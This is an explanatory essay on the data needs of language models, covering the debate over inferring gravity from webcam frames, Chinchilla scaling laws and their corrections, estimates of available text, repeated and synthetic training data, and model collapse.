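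In a detailed 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal takes the passage to mean that Newtonian gravity would be near the top of the AI's list after three frames, and that general relativity would be reasonably likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. On a weaker reading, the AI only writes down the equations among many others, which titotal considers uninteresting because a monkey at a typewriter could do the same.

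The reply accepts that the first few frames would be very informative. One image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, markings near its centre will have moved further than those near its edge, and some will have vanished on one side while others appeared on the opposite side. That is good evidence of a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame provides only just enough positions to estimate one acceleration, and checking whether the acceleration stays constant takes a fourth. After the first few frames, new ones add less and less, because they mostly repeat what the AI has already worked out.

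The main objection is that simpler laws fit the frames at least as well. The ground might push or pull everything at a fixed rate, the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, yet two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other. To explain the fall with Newton's law, the AI would have to assume an object outside the picture about 10^25 times as massive as anything in it, with its centre millions of times further away than anything visible.

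A webcam could not detect the gravitational attraction between the apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force. (The acceleration in titotal's post is about ten times too small, but correcting it does not affect the argument.) The AI also could not check that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre.

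titotal then describes what it took to settle these questions. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish used a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance inside a case that kept out the wind. Evidence for general relativity over Newton came from a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from photographs taken during an eclipse that showed the Sun bending starlight by less than a thousandth of a degree. Frames of an apple contain none of this. The post ends with a trick. Its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer-generated, and the software that made them contained neither theory of gravity.

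The simplest reply is that these objections refute a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. A reasoner that can keep billions of theories in mind could include general relativity among them while giving it very little weight.

A better answer is that Solomonoff's prior measures a theory's simplicity by its length, not by the time it takes to run. General relativity is hard to calculate with, but its central equation is short. On this view, it doesn't matter that someone simulating a falling apple would never bother with curved spacetime. However, Einstein had strong reasons to look for such a theory, including what physicists had learned about light and electromagnetism. It is far from obvious that a reasoner without that background would find curved spacetime natural.

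Defenders can also point out that besides a falling object, the frames show shadows, reflections and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. The existence of a camera is also evidence about what kind of universe this is. A reasoner might learn about light first and reach relativity from there, as Einstein did. But a webcam records only three broad bands of colour at each point, which is too little to reconstruct a spectrum.

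The laws of physics are probably the smaller part of what the AI would have to work out. A program that reproduces the frames must specify the camera, the lighting, the apple and everything else that affects the picture, as well as a law of motion. Some defenders guess that the laws would fit in about a kilobyte and the rest in about a megabyte. A raw webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels is also about a megabyte, but much of that is redundant, and the second and third frames mostly repeat the first. Three frames may therefore not be enough to determine the whole explanation, even though they contain far more bits than the laws do.

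Solomonoff's prior gives an explanation a higher probability the shorter its total length. Suppose that "everything here accelerates downwards at a fixed rate" leads to a program 1,000 bits shorter than one with curved spacetime and an unseen planet. The shorter program then starts out 2^1,000 times as probable, and frames that both programs predict equally well will never change that ratio. General relativity could still end up more probable if a short set of laws for a whole universe also explained why there are apples and cameras, because the program wouldn't need to describe them separately. Nobody has shown that three frames would be enough for this. Yudkowsky's literal claim can therefore be right even if the frames of the apple do little to support general relativity, since the theory would be on the list mainly because it is short.

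### Information and computation

Even if the frames contained enough information, the AI would still have to find the explanation. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, whose pseudonymous author has a doctorate in computer science, distinguishes what data implies from what a reasoner can work out in a reasonable time.

Encryption shows how large that difference can be. Suppose someone scrambles a message with a 256-bit key. In principle, a few hundred bits of the original text and the scrambled version are normally enough to identify the key. But if the cipher is good, finding the key means searching through about 10^77 possibilities. Aaronson uses a similar argument to show that, if secure ciphers exist, there are patterns that no practical learner can find however many examples it has, because it lacks the computing power to use the information in them.

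Better algorithms can reduce the computation a problem takes, but not the information needed under a given prior. The essay's example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. A map contains all the information needed, but 200 cities allow about 10^372 routes, too many to try them all. Specialised programs have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out most routes without checking them individually. The essay's conclusion that a couple of hundred cities are already too many to solve is therefore true only of trying every route.

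The essay also argues that a reasoner can take shortcuts only by reusing knowledge it already has, so a system that starts with none will always need a lot of data and time to train. This is plausible, but the essay gives no figure for how much. As one commenter noted, the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so the head start people get from evolution may be fairly compact. Yudkowsky also doubts that any real system could come close to the theoretical limit, though he would not bet against it at extreme odds.

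### What no reasoner could work out

Some questions can't be answered from the available data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of a person who says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. No reasoner, however intelligent, could work out the sex of the third from that statement, though new data such as a family photograph might settle it. Similarly, a better learner could infer more of the financial analyst's working steps from any traces in the finished spreadsheets, but someone would have to record the steps that left no trace.

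In chaotic systems, by contrast, the relevant facts exist but nobody can measure them precisely enough, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. After 20 days they will be about 1,000 times as large, so forecasting 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy requires starting measurements about 1,000 times as precise. If the only way to get that precision is to average more independent readings, it takes about a million times as many, because halving the error requires four times the readings. Sotala describes this exponential growth in the measurements needed as a limit on any intelligence, and suggests that something similar may apply to predicting human societies. People may still be far from this limit, however. A superhuman forecaster could do better than today's by making fuller use of the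 same measurements, building a more accurate model of the atmosphere, or working out which new measurements would help most.

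## How does performance depend on data, model size and compute?

Researchers use experiments to find out how much text a real neural network will need, because they can't work it out from the limits for an ideal reasoner. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's loss, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that gives loss in terms of parameters, data or compute.

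### How 20 tokens per parameter became the standard

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor compute was the limit, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent. Larger models also reached a given loss after fewer tokens. They concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should have about 5.5 times as many parameters but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

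Developers took this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, had about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind checked that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as many of each. At the sizes they considered, this came to about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, with about the same compute. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU,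 a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60 per cent for Gopher.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually shrink it over a training run, and the loss drops further as the adjustments get finer. Kaplan and colleagues planned their runs for one fixed length and used readings from part-way through in place of shorter runs. A half-finished run has a higher loss than a run planned to end at that point, so short training looked worse than it was. This distorted the trend from small budgets to large ones. Later studies, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews, also attributed part of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Their count left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small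 model.

The Chinchilla results also contained an error. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways, and the third, a formula for the loss, implied about 70 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and it had produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

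### The formula and the best use of compute

The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E stands for the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. The other four letters are constants that researchers choose to fit the results.

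| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The exponents are small, so returns diminish quickly. Halving the data term requires multiplying D by 2^(1/β). With β = 0.28, that is about 12 times as much data, and halving the term again requires another factor of 12. With the corrected exponent, each halving takes about 6.7 times as much data. Halving the size term takes seven or eight times as many parameters under either fit.

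The best split of a fixed compute budget follows from the formula. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so making the model 1 per cent larger means training it on about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The size term then shrinks by α per cent of itself and the data term grows by β per cent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If the left side were bigger, the developer could lower the loss by making the model larger, and if the right side were bigger, by using more data. Together with the compute formula, this condition makes the best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)), where C is the compute. With the corrected constants, the exponents are 0.51 for N and 0.49 for D, so a hundred times the compute needs about ten times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters should train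 on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion on 216 trillion.

These figures are the amounts of data that give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, assuming that fresh text is free and unlimited. If text were scarce and computing power were plentiful, the best choice under the same formula would be a bigger model trained on fewer tokens.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also not fixed. DeepSeek researchers, whose work Besiroglu and colleagues cite, found that the best ratio is lower when the data is of higher quality.

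### Why developers train small models for longer

Most developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The table draws on Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* dataset, which runs to mid-2025, and on *synthetic pretraining tracker*, which covers openly available models up to February 2026. The figure for the smaller Llama 3 model is from *Scaling laws*, a textbook chapter, and the DeepSeek figures for 2026 are calculated from the sizes in DeepSeek's technical report. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the last column counts only those active parameters.

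| Model | Year | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2024 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 2025 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 484 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 38 | 713 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 21 | 673 |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 training tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. That budget excludes the compute needed to use the model. Each token a trained model reads or writes for a customer takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model half the size takes half as much compute to run. This is a reason to train a smaller model on more tokens than that ratio implies.

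Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, can match Chinchilla's loss if it trains on about 2.6 times as many tokens, or 3.6 trillion. The extra data lowers the data term by as much as the smaller size raises the size term. Training takes 30 per cent more compute, but the smaller model then uses 70 billion fewer operations for every token it processes in use. It makes up the difference after about 2.5 trillion tokens, and a popular chatbot can easily process more than that.

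Extra data can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. Below about 11 billion parameters, the loss from limited size alone is greater than Chinchilla's combined loss from limited size and limited data. A model that small could not match Chinchilla with any amount of extra data, if the kind of text and the training methods stayed the same.

Most of the mixture-of-experts models are close to Chinchilla's ratio if you count all their parameters, but they exceed it by a factor of 20 to 36 if you count only the active ones. Neither count is strictly comparable, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived the ratio from models that use every parameter for every token.

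### How much data could a larger model save?

Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the Chinchilla formula to argue that increasing a model's size cannot make it learn from as little text as a person does. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each one counts as a parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of a frontier model, which Patel roughly puts at five trillion parameters.

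The argument takes the most generous case, a model with infinitely many parameters. In a compute-optimal model, the size term equals β/α times the data term, so the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term. If it trains on a smaller number of tokens, D′, and ends at the same loss, its data term must account for the whole of that amount:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

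Rearranging this gives the saving in data:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues give a data saving of a factor of 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. The corrected constants give 7.1. A and B cancel out, so the saving doesn't depend on the original model's size. A model 20 times larger, to match the brain, would get more than half of this benefit, needing about a quarter of the data.

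DeepSeek's 2026 model trained on about 165,000 times as much language as a person takes in while growing up, so cutting its data by a factor of seven or eight would make little difference. Patel leaves out that enlarging a model saves more data if the model was trained past the compute-optimal point, because more of its loss comes from its small size. For DeepSeek's model, the corrected formula gives a saving of about 8 times if all its parameters count, and about 77 times if only the active ones do. Even with the larger saving, it would still need about 2,000 times as much text as a person.

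For an infinitely large model that reads a human-scale 200 million tokens once, the formula gives a loss of about 3.7, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. A loss of 3.7 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 42 equally likely tokens, and 1.97 to choosing among about seven. The estimate for 200 million tokens is a large extrapolation, since the smallest training runs used to fit the formula had five billion.

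### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula is least trustworthy for an infinitely large model trained on limited data, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to single-pass training, in which a model never sees the same text twice. A developer with plenty of compute and little text would train on the same text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that making a model larger in this situation eventually raises the loss, unless the developer adds strong safeguards against memorising the text.

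Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the formula under these conditions in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on between 100 and 400 million different tokens, and searched for the best number of passes and the best settings in each case. Going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowered the loss more for larger models, which makes sense because a very small model can't absorb everything in 100 million tokens and so gains little from more. The formula doesn't capture this, because it simply adds the size and data terms, which implies the same reduction for every model.

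Xu and colleagues propose a formula in which model size and data interact. When they fitted both formulas to the smaller datasets and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens, theirs had about a fifth of the other's error.

The problem isn't confined to repeated text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined two large sets of ordinary training runs and found that the Chinchilla formula was accurate in the middle of the range. It was off by several per cent where models had unusually little or unusually much data for their size. They changed it to

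L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. On their two main datasets, the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45. The original Chinchilla measurements gave a value much closer to 1, so the strength of the interaction seems to depend on the data and the training setup.

Patel's premise, that size and data affect the loss independently, is therefore wrong in general, but the conclusion is better supported. In the new formula, k applies to the whole bracket, so it drops out of the calculation and the saving is still (1 + β/α)^(1/β). The fitted exponents are different, and they give a saving of 7.7 times on one dataset and 2.7 times on the other, which is no larger than before.

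In the experiments with repeated text, increasing model size had also nearly stopped helping, while more text would have helped a great deal. With 100 million tokens, the 1.4-billion-parameter model of Xu and colleagues reached a loss of 3.34, and their formula predicts that an infinitely large model would reach 3.30. The formula also predicts that doubling the data from 200 to 400 million tokens would lower an infinitely large model's loss by about 0.23.

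All of this assumes a particular network design and training method. A better learning algorithm would have different constants or follow a different formula, and Patel thinks people are on "a different scaling curve". The calculation rules out reaching human sample efficiency by enlarging present models, but it doesn't limit what other algorithms could do.

The new formula also casts doubt on E. On one of the two datasets, Videau and colleagues estimated E at 0.45 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 with their own. They don't conclude that a model could predict text almost perfectly. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so we can't tell how much of the remaining loss is a floor and how much would disappear with more scale. This uncertainty also affects the best ratio of tokens to parameters. For compute budgets at the frontier, the two formulas give ratios that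 differ by as much as a factor of 100.

### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is related to what people care about, namely what the model can do. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every kind of text in a standard collection, and it did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. But it did worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios, and no one could have predicted those four from the scaling formula.

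Loss is a poor guide to particular skills because it averages over every token. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of that token from 0.01 to 0.5. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.69, which could be the difference between failing and often succeeding. But the average loss falls by only 0.004, and a model could get the same improvement by predicting commas slightly better.

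Xu and colleagues looked at where such improvements come from by comparing two models with 1.4 billion parameters, one of which had a loss 0.03 lower because of a different training method. Among the tokens where that model's advantage was largest, 63 per cent were continuations of words or parts of words, and 12 per cent were punctuation marks. Many came after a rare name or a garbled piece of web text.

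A small change in loss can affect test scores unevenly, as it did with the same two models. The better model scored 10 percentage points higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but its scores on six other tests changed by between −0.1 and 2.2 points. Even the BoolQ gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the weaker model scored 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing, and the better one only 55.

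The savings of seven or eight times are for models that reach the same loss, but nobody judges a doctor or an engineer by how well they predict the next token. A system might match an engineer's skill at a loss far above or below that of today's models, and we can't tell which from scaling laws.

Reinforcement learning makes pretraining loss an even weaker predictor of what a model can do, because the loss doesn't measure the skills that reinforcement learning adds. A developer who knew a planned model's exact loss would still not know whether the model could prove a new theorem.

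## Can training continue when new human text runs short?

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, developers need about ten times as much text for every hundredfold increase in compute, on the assumption that they can always find more. Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at about 3 per cent a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining roughly quadruples each year. After five years at those rates, developers would have about 1,000 times as much compute and would need about 30 times as much text under the formula, but the web would contain only about 16 per cent more.

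### How much text exists, and how much do developers use?

DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens is among the largest disclosed totals. The Chinese company Alibaba had already used about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Four of the six *K2-Horizon* models trained on 22 trillion tokens, and the largest trained on 15.1 trillion. *Motif 3* used 12.5 trillion, about 70 per cent of it from Nemotron, a collection of datasets published by the chip company Nvidia. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of about 12 trillion for a South Korean model.

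These totals include synthetic and repeated text, and outsiders usually can't work out how much of the rest was written by people. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosing information about pretraining. Of the 27 releases that made the parameters public but little of the data or code, 23 gave the size of the training set, but none gave an adequate breakdown by subject. DeepSeek met six of the 24 requirements with its earlier models and only three with its latest.

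*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of how much text exists, which was revised in 2024. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion pages. At an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, the index would hold somewhat over 400 trillion tokens. The full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion.

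| Source | Central estimate (trillions of tokens) | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| The whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, as equivalent text | 300 | not given |
| Video, as equivalent text | 1,350 | not given |

Much of this text is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. But a model can train on good text more than once, and they count this repetition as increasing the stock three to five times. The two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, of which only about 100 trillion would be distinct text.

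Even 100 trillion tokens may be more than a developer can collect in practice. The K2-Horizon team combined Common Crawl with two other large crawls and with sources such as Wikipedia, court records and scientific papers. After cleaning the data, they had 6.75 trillion tokens of web documents, not counting some public datasets and a separate collection in 17 languages.

In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would begin training on the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. This would happen about a year sooner if developers kept training small models for longer than is compute-optimal. The forecast assumed that the largest training sets, then about 10 trillion tokens, would keep growing about 2.4-fold a year until limits on compute slowed their growth.

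The early end of that range now looks wrong, at least for developers who disclose their figures. At the old growth rate, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would have become about 58 trillion in 2026, but the disclosed totals are still between 30 and 40 trillion, less than a tenth of the effective stock of 400 trillion. If growth resumed at that rate from DeepSeek's 33 trillion, a training set would reach the full stock in about three years. The central date of 2028 may therefore be only slightly early, but the disclosed figures since 2025 don't show the growth it depends on.

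Developers run short of some kinds of text before others, so a single date for when text runs out is also misleading. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematical and medical text, and text in languages other than English as acutely scarce. K2-Horizon's developers generated 10 trillion tokens even though the web holds far more raw text than they used. They did so partly because they wanted material that web pages rarely contain, such as explicit step-by-step reasoning.

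Training on all private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, even though Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. It would also seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

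### Reading the same text again

The simplest response is to repeat the data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how repetition affects performance. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes, or epochs, over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

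They fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over the same text are then worth one pass over 3.7U fresh tokens, and 16 passes are worth one over about 10.5U. More passes can never be worth more than 16U fresh tokens.

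The formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition because it can't represent extra passes doing harm. In experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, some models that made 44 passes began to overfit part-way through training, which means they memorised quirks of their training text and got worse at predicting text they hadn't seen.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text by comparing runs that repeated text with runs on fresh text. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. In models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, the same drop took about ten passes.

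Larger models can make fewer useful passes over a fixed amount of text. The best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. Chai and Xiong also used a fitted formula to estimate that, with 500 million different tokens, a model with 164 million parameters making about five passes would reach the lowest loss. Spending more compute on a larger model or more passes would make the predictions worse.

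The order of the repeats also matters. Repeating one chunk of text several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with repeating the whole dataset. Lower-quality text may not be worth repeating. Solar Open 2's developers trained on 10 trillion tokens of general text, then filtered the same collection to a much higher standard and trained on another trillion tokens from it.

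Developers can also fill the gap with code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into a limited supply of ordinary text could double the effective number of tokens, even though they tested the models only on ordinary language.

### Getting more from 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues studied how good a model could get if text were fixed and compute unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's estimate of how much language a person takes in by adulthood. With ordinary settings, more passes over the text and larger models both stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss they could reach was 3.75.

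The first improvement was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it away from zero, so the model is less likely to retain a pattern that appears in only one document. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, the value used for GPT-3, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2. At the learning rate they used for those models, this shrinks each parameter by about 0.3 per cent per step instead of 0.01 per cent.

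After they tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size, larger models were better again. The loss closely followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. One ever-larger model would therefore approach a loss of 3.43, and on this formula a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of that.

The next improvement was to average the predictions of a group of models, called an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained each model on the same 200 million tokens, but with a different random starting point and a different order of text. The models learn somewhat different patterns and make different mistakes, which averaging dilutes. Three models with 300 million parameters each were better than the 3.43 limit for a single model. A very large ensemble would approach 3.34, or 3.27 if each model made more passes with weaker decay.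 Those settings make each model overfit more but improve the ensemble.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Loss | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight decay, best model | 3.75 | trained |
| Strong weight decay, one ever-larger model | 3.43 | extrapolated |
| Tuned ensemble of ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | extrapolated |
| Ensemble of ever more, ever-larger models | 3.17 | extrapolated |
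| Ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | trained |
| One 300-million-parameter model distilled from those eight | 3.36 | trained |

The ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17, which is a limit that no real system reaches. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the ordinary recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

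Running several models for every prediction takes a lot of computing power, but distillation avoids most of this by training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Here the teacher was the ensemble of eight, which generated new text. The student, a single new model, trained on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of its size trained without a teacher. The student kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters. Even a teacher of the same size as the student lowered the student's loss.

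Kim and colleagues also tested a more practical case by giving a pretrained model with three billion parameters extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but part of it comes from better settings. Smaller batches accounted for about four of the ten points gained over the original settings, and the run on 73 billion tokens used the original settings.

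### Do the savings hold at larger scales?

Kim and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings. They predict that the saving will persist with more data because their fitted curves for the different recipes have nearly the same shape. However, DeepSeek's training set is about 20,000 times as large as their largest. Each curve also has three adjustable constants but was fitted to only four points. For the combined recipe, each of those points is itself an extrapolation, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones.

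Xu and colleagues followed up this work in June 2026 with another way to discourage memorising. Their method, masked-input regularisation, hides random tokens in a second copy of each passage and trains the model to predict the next token from that copy too. The hidden tokens keep the model from relying so heavily on exact wording. Added to strong weight decay, the method lowered the loss of their model with 1.4 billion parameters by 0.03, but that of a model with 72 million parameters by only 0.006. The researchers estimate that the method is worth about 1.3 times as much text.

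Xu and colleagues also found that weak weight decay had misled earlier researchers. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order, had seemed to get much more out of repeated text than ordinary models do. With the usual weight decay, they saw the same advantage, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. A method's apparent saving in data may therefore shrink once researchers tune the method they compare it with.

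The two groups' formulas also disagree about what happens with much more text. For an infinitely large model, the scaling law of Xu and colleagues becomes

L = 0.31 + 2.25 / U^0.125

where U is the number of different tokens in billions. Each doubling of the text removes about 8 per cent of the loss above 0.31. The curves of Kim and colleagues instead level off at about 1.9, although both groups took their text from the same web collection. Both formulas fit experiments with a few hundred million tokens, but they would give very different forecasts for trillions. The experiments are good evidence that careful training can save a factor of several at small scale. They can't yet tell us the factor for a frontier model.

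DeepSeek apparently hasn't needed to change its settings yet. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a weight decay of 0.1, the usual value. Its largest model was trained on 21 tokens per parameter. Kim and colleagues' largest models had only one unique token for every seven parameters, so they had far more capacity to memorise their data.

### New text from old text, and from no text at all

Synthetic data can increase the supply of training text, but the model that generates it needs a source of knowledge. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2025) use only the limited collection of text they already have. They find pairs of related documents in it and train a model to write the second document of each pair given the first. The model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and a new model trains on these together with the originals. This worked better than repeating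 the originals, but not as well as training on much more real text.

The new documents can't contain facts about the world that were missing from the collection. But in ordinary pretraining, a model learns mainly from patterns within each document, while a generator trained on pairs of documents can also use patterns that link them. The generator then expresses the same ideas in new ways, which makes them easier for the next model to learn. Distillation from a teacher of the same size seems to help for a similar reason. In both cases, extra computation makes better use of information the developer already has.

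*Training language models via neural cellular automata* (Lee et al., 2026) uses no human text in the first stage of training. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a rule sets each cell's next state from the current states of the cells around it. In the neural version, the rule is a small neural network. A program runs many different rules and turns the resulting patterns into tokens, and the language model learns to predict these tokens before it trains on text.

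The patterns contain no facts or vocabulary, so whatever carries over must be more general, such as the ability to work out a hidden rule from examples. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) concludes that first training a model on artificial data still helps at larger scale, though not by teaching it grammar in advance. This early training could reduce how much text a model needs, but the model would still have to learn everything it knows about the world from text.

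The largest of these examples is K2-Horizon, whose synthetic text includes step-by-step reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks. Its developers found that variety was the main constraint, because a generator running at that scale easily repeats a few patterns. They therefore combined independent features of each request at random, with 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone, and based some of the text on documents retrieved from the web. Because repetitive text compresses better, they tested the final output by compressing it, and found that it compressed about as much as human-made web text and code.

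The developers didn't check most of the synthetic text. They counted an error such as "2 + 2 = 5" in a solution as one wrong token among thousands of useful ones, and removed only larger faults such as endless loops. The largest model ranked first or second on most coding and agent tests against four other open models of its time, but it was weaker in expert-level science. This shows that a model can be competitive after training on trillions of unchecked synthetic tokens, but not how the same model would have done with 10 trillion more tokens of human text.

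The final training mix still relied heavily on human text from the web, because larger models gain more from it. In small trial runs, a mix with more mathematics and instruction data looked best, but the developers' scaling laws predicted that it would be the worst of three mixes for a model with 32 billion parameters.

*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and uses only synthetic data. It reports small models that match or trail others trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens. That comparison leaves out the generator's own training data, so it's better evidence that a good generator can concentrate useful material than that a model can do without human writing. The paper also finds that loss levels off at a lower value on synthetic text, but that may only mean that synthetic text is easier to predict.

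### When does synthetic text ruin a model?

The main worry about synthetic data is model collapse. Suppose a phrase makes up a millionth of human text. Even if a model reproduced human text perfectly, a sample of a million phrases from it would have a 37 per cent chance of missing that phrase. If it did, a second model trained only on the sample would have no examples of the phrase to learn from, and neither would any later model in the chain. Each round loses more rare material, and mistakes accumulate.

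In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each model in a chain on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, one passage about medieval buildings had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

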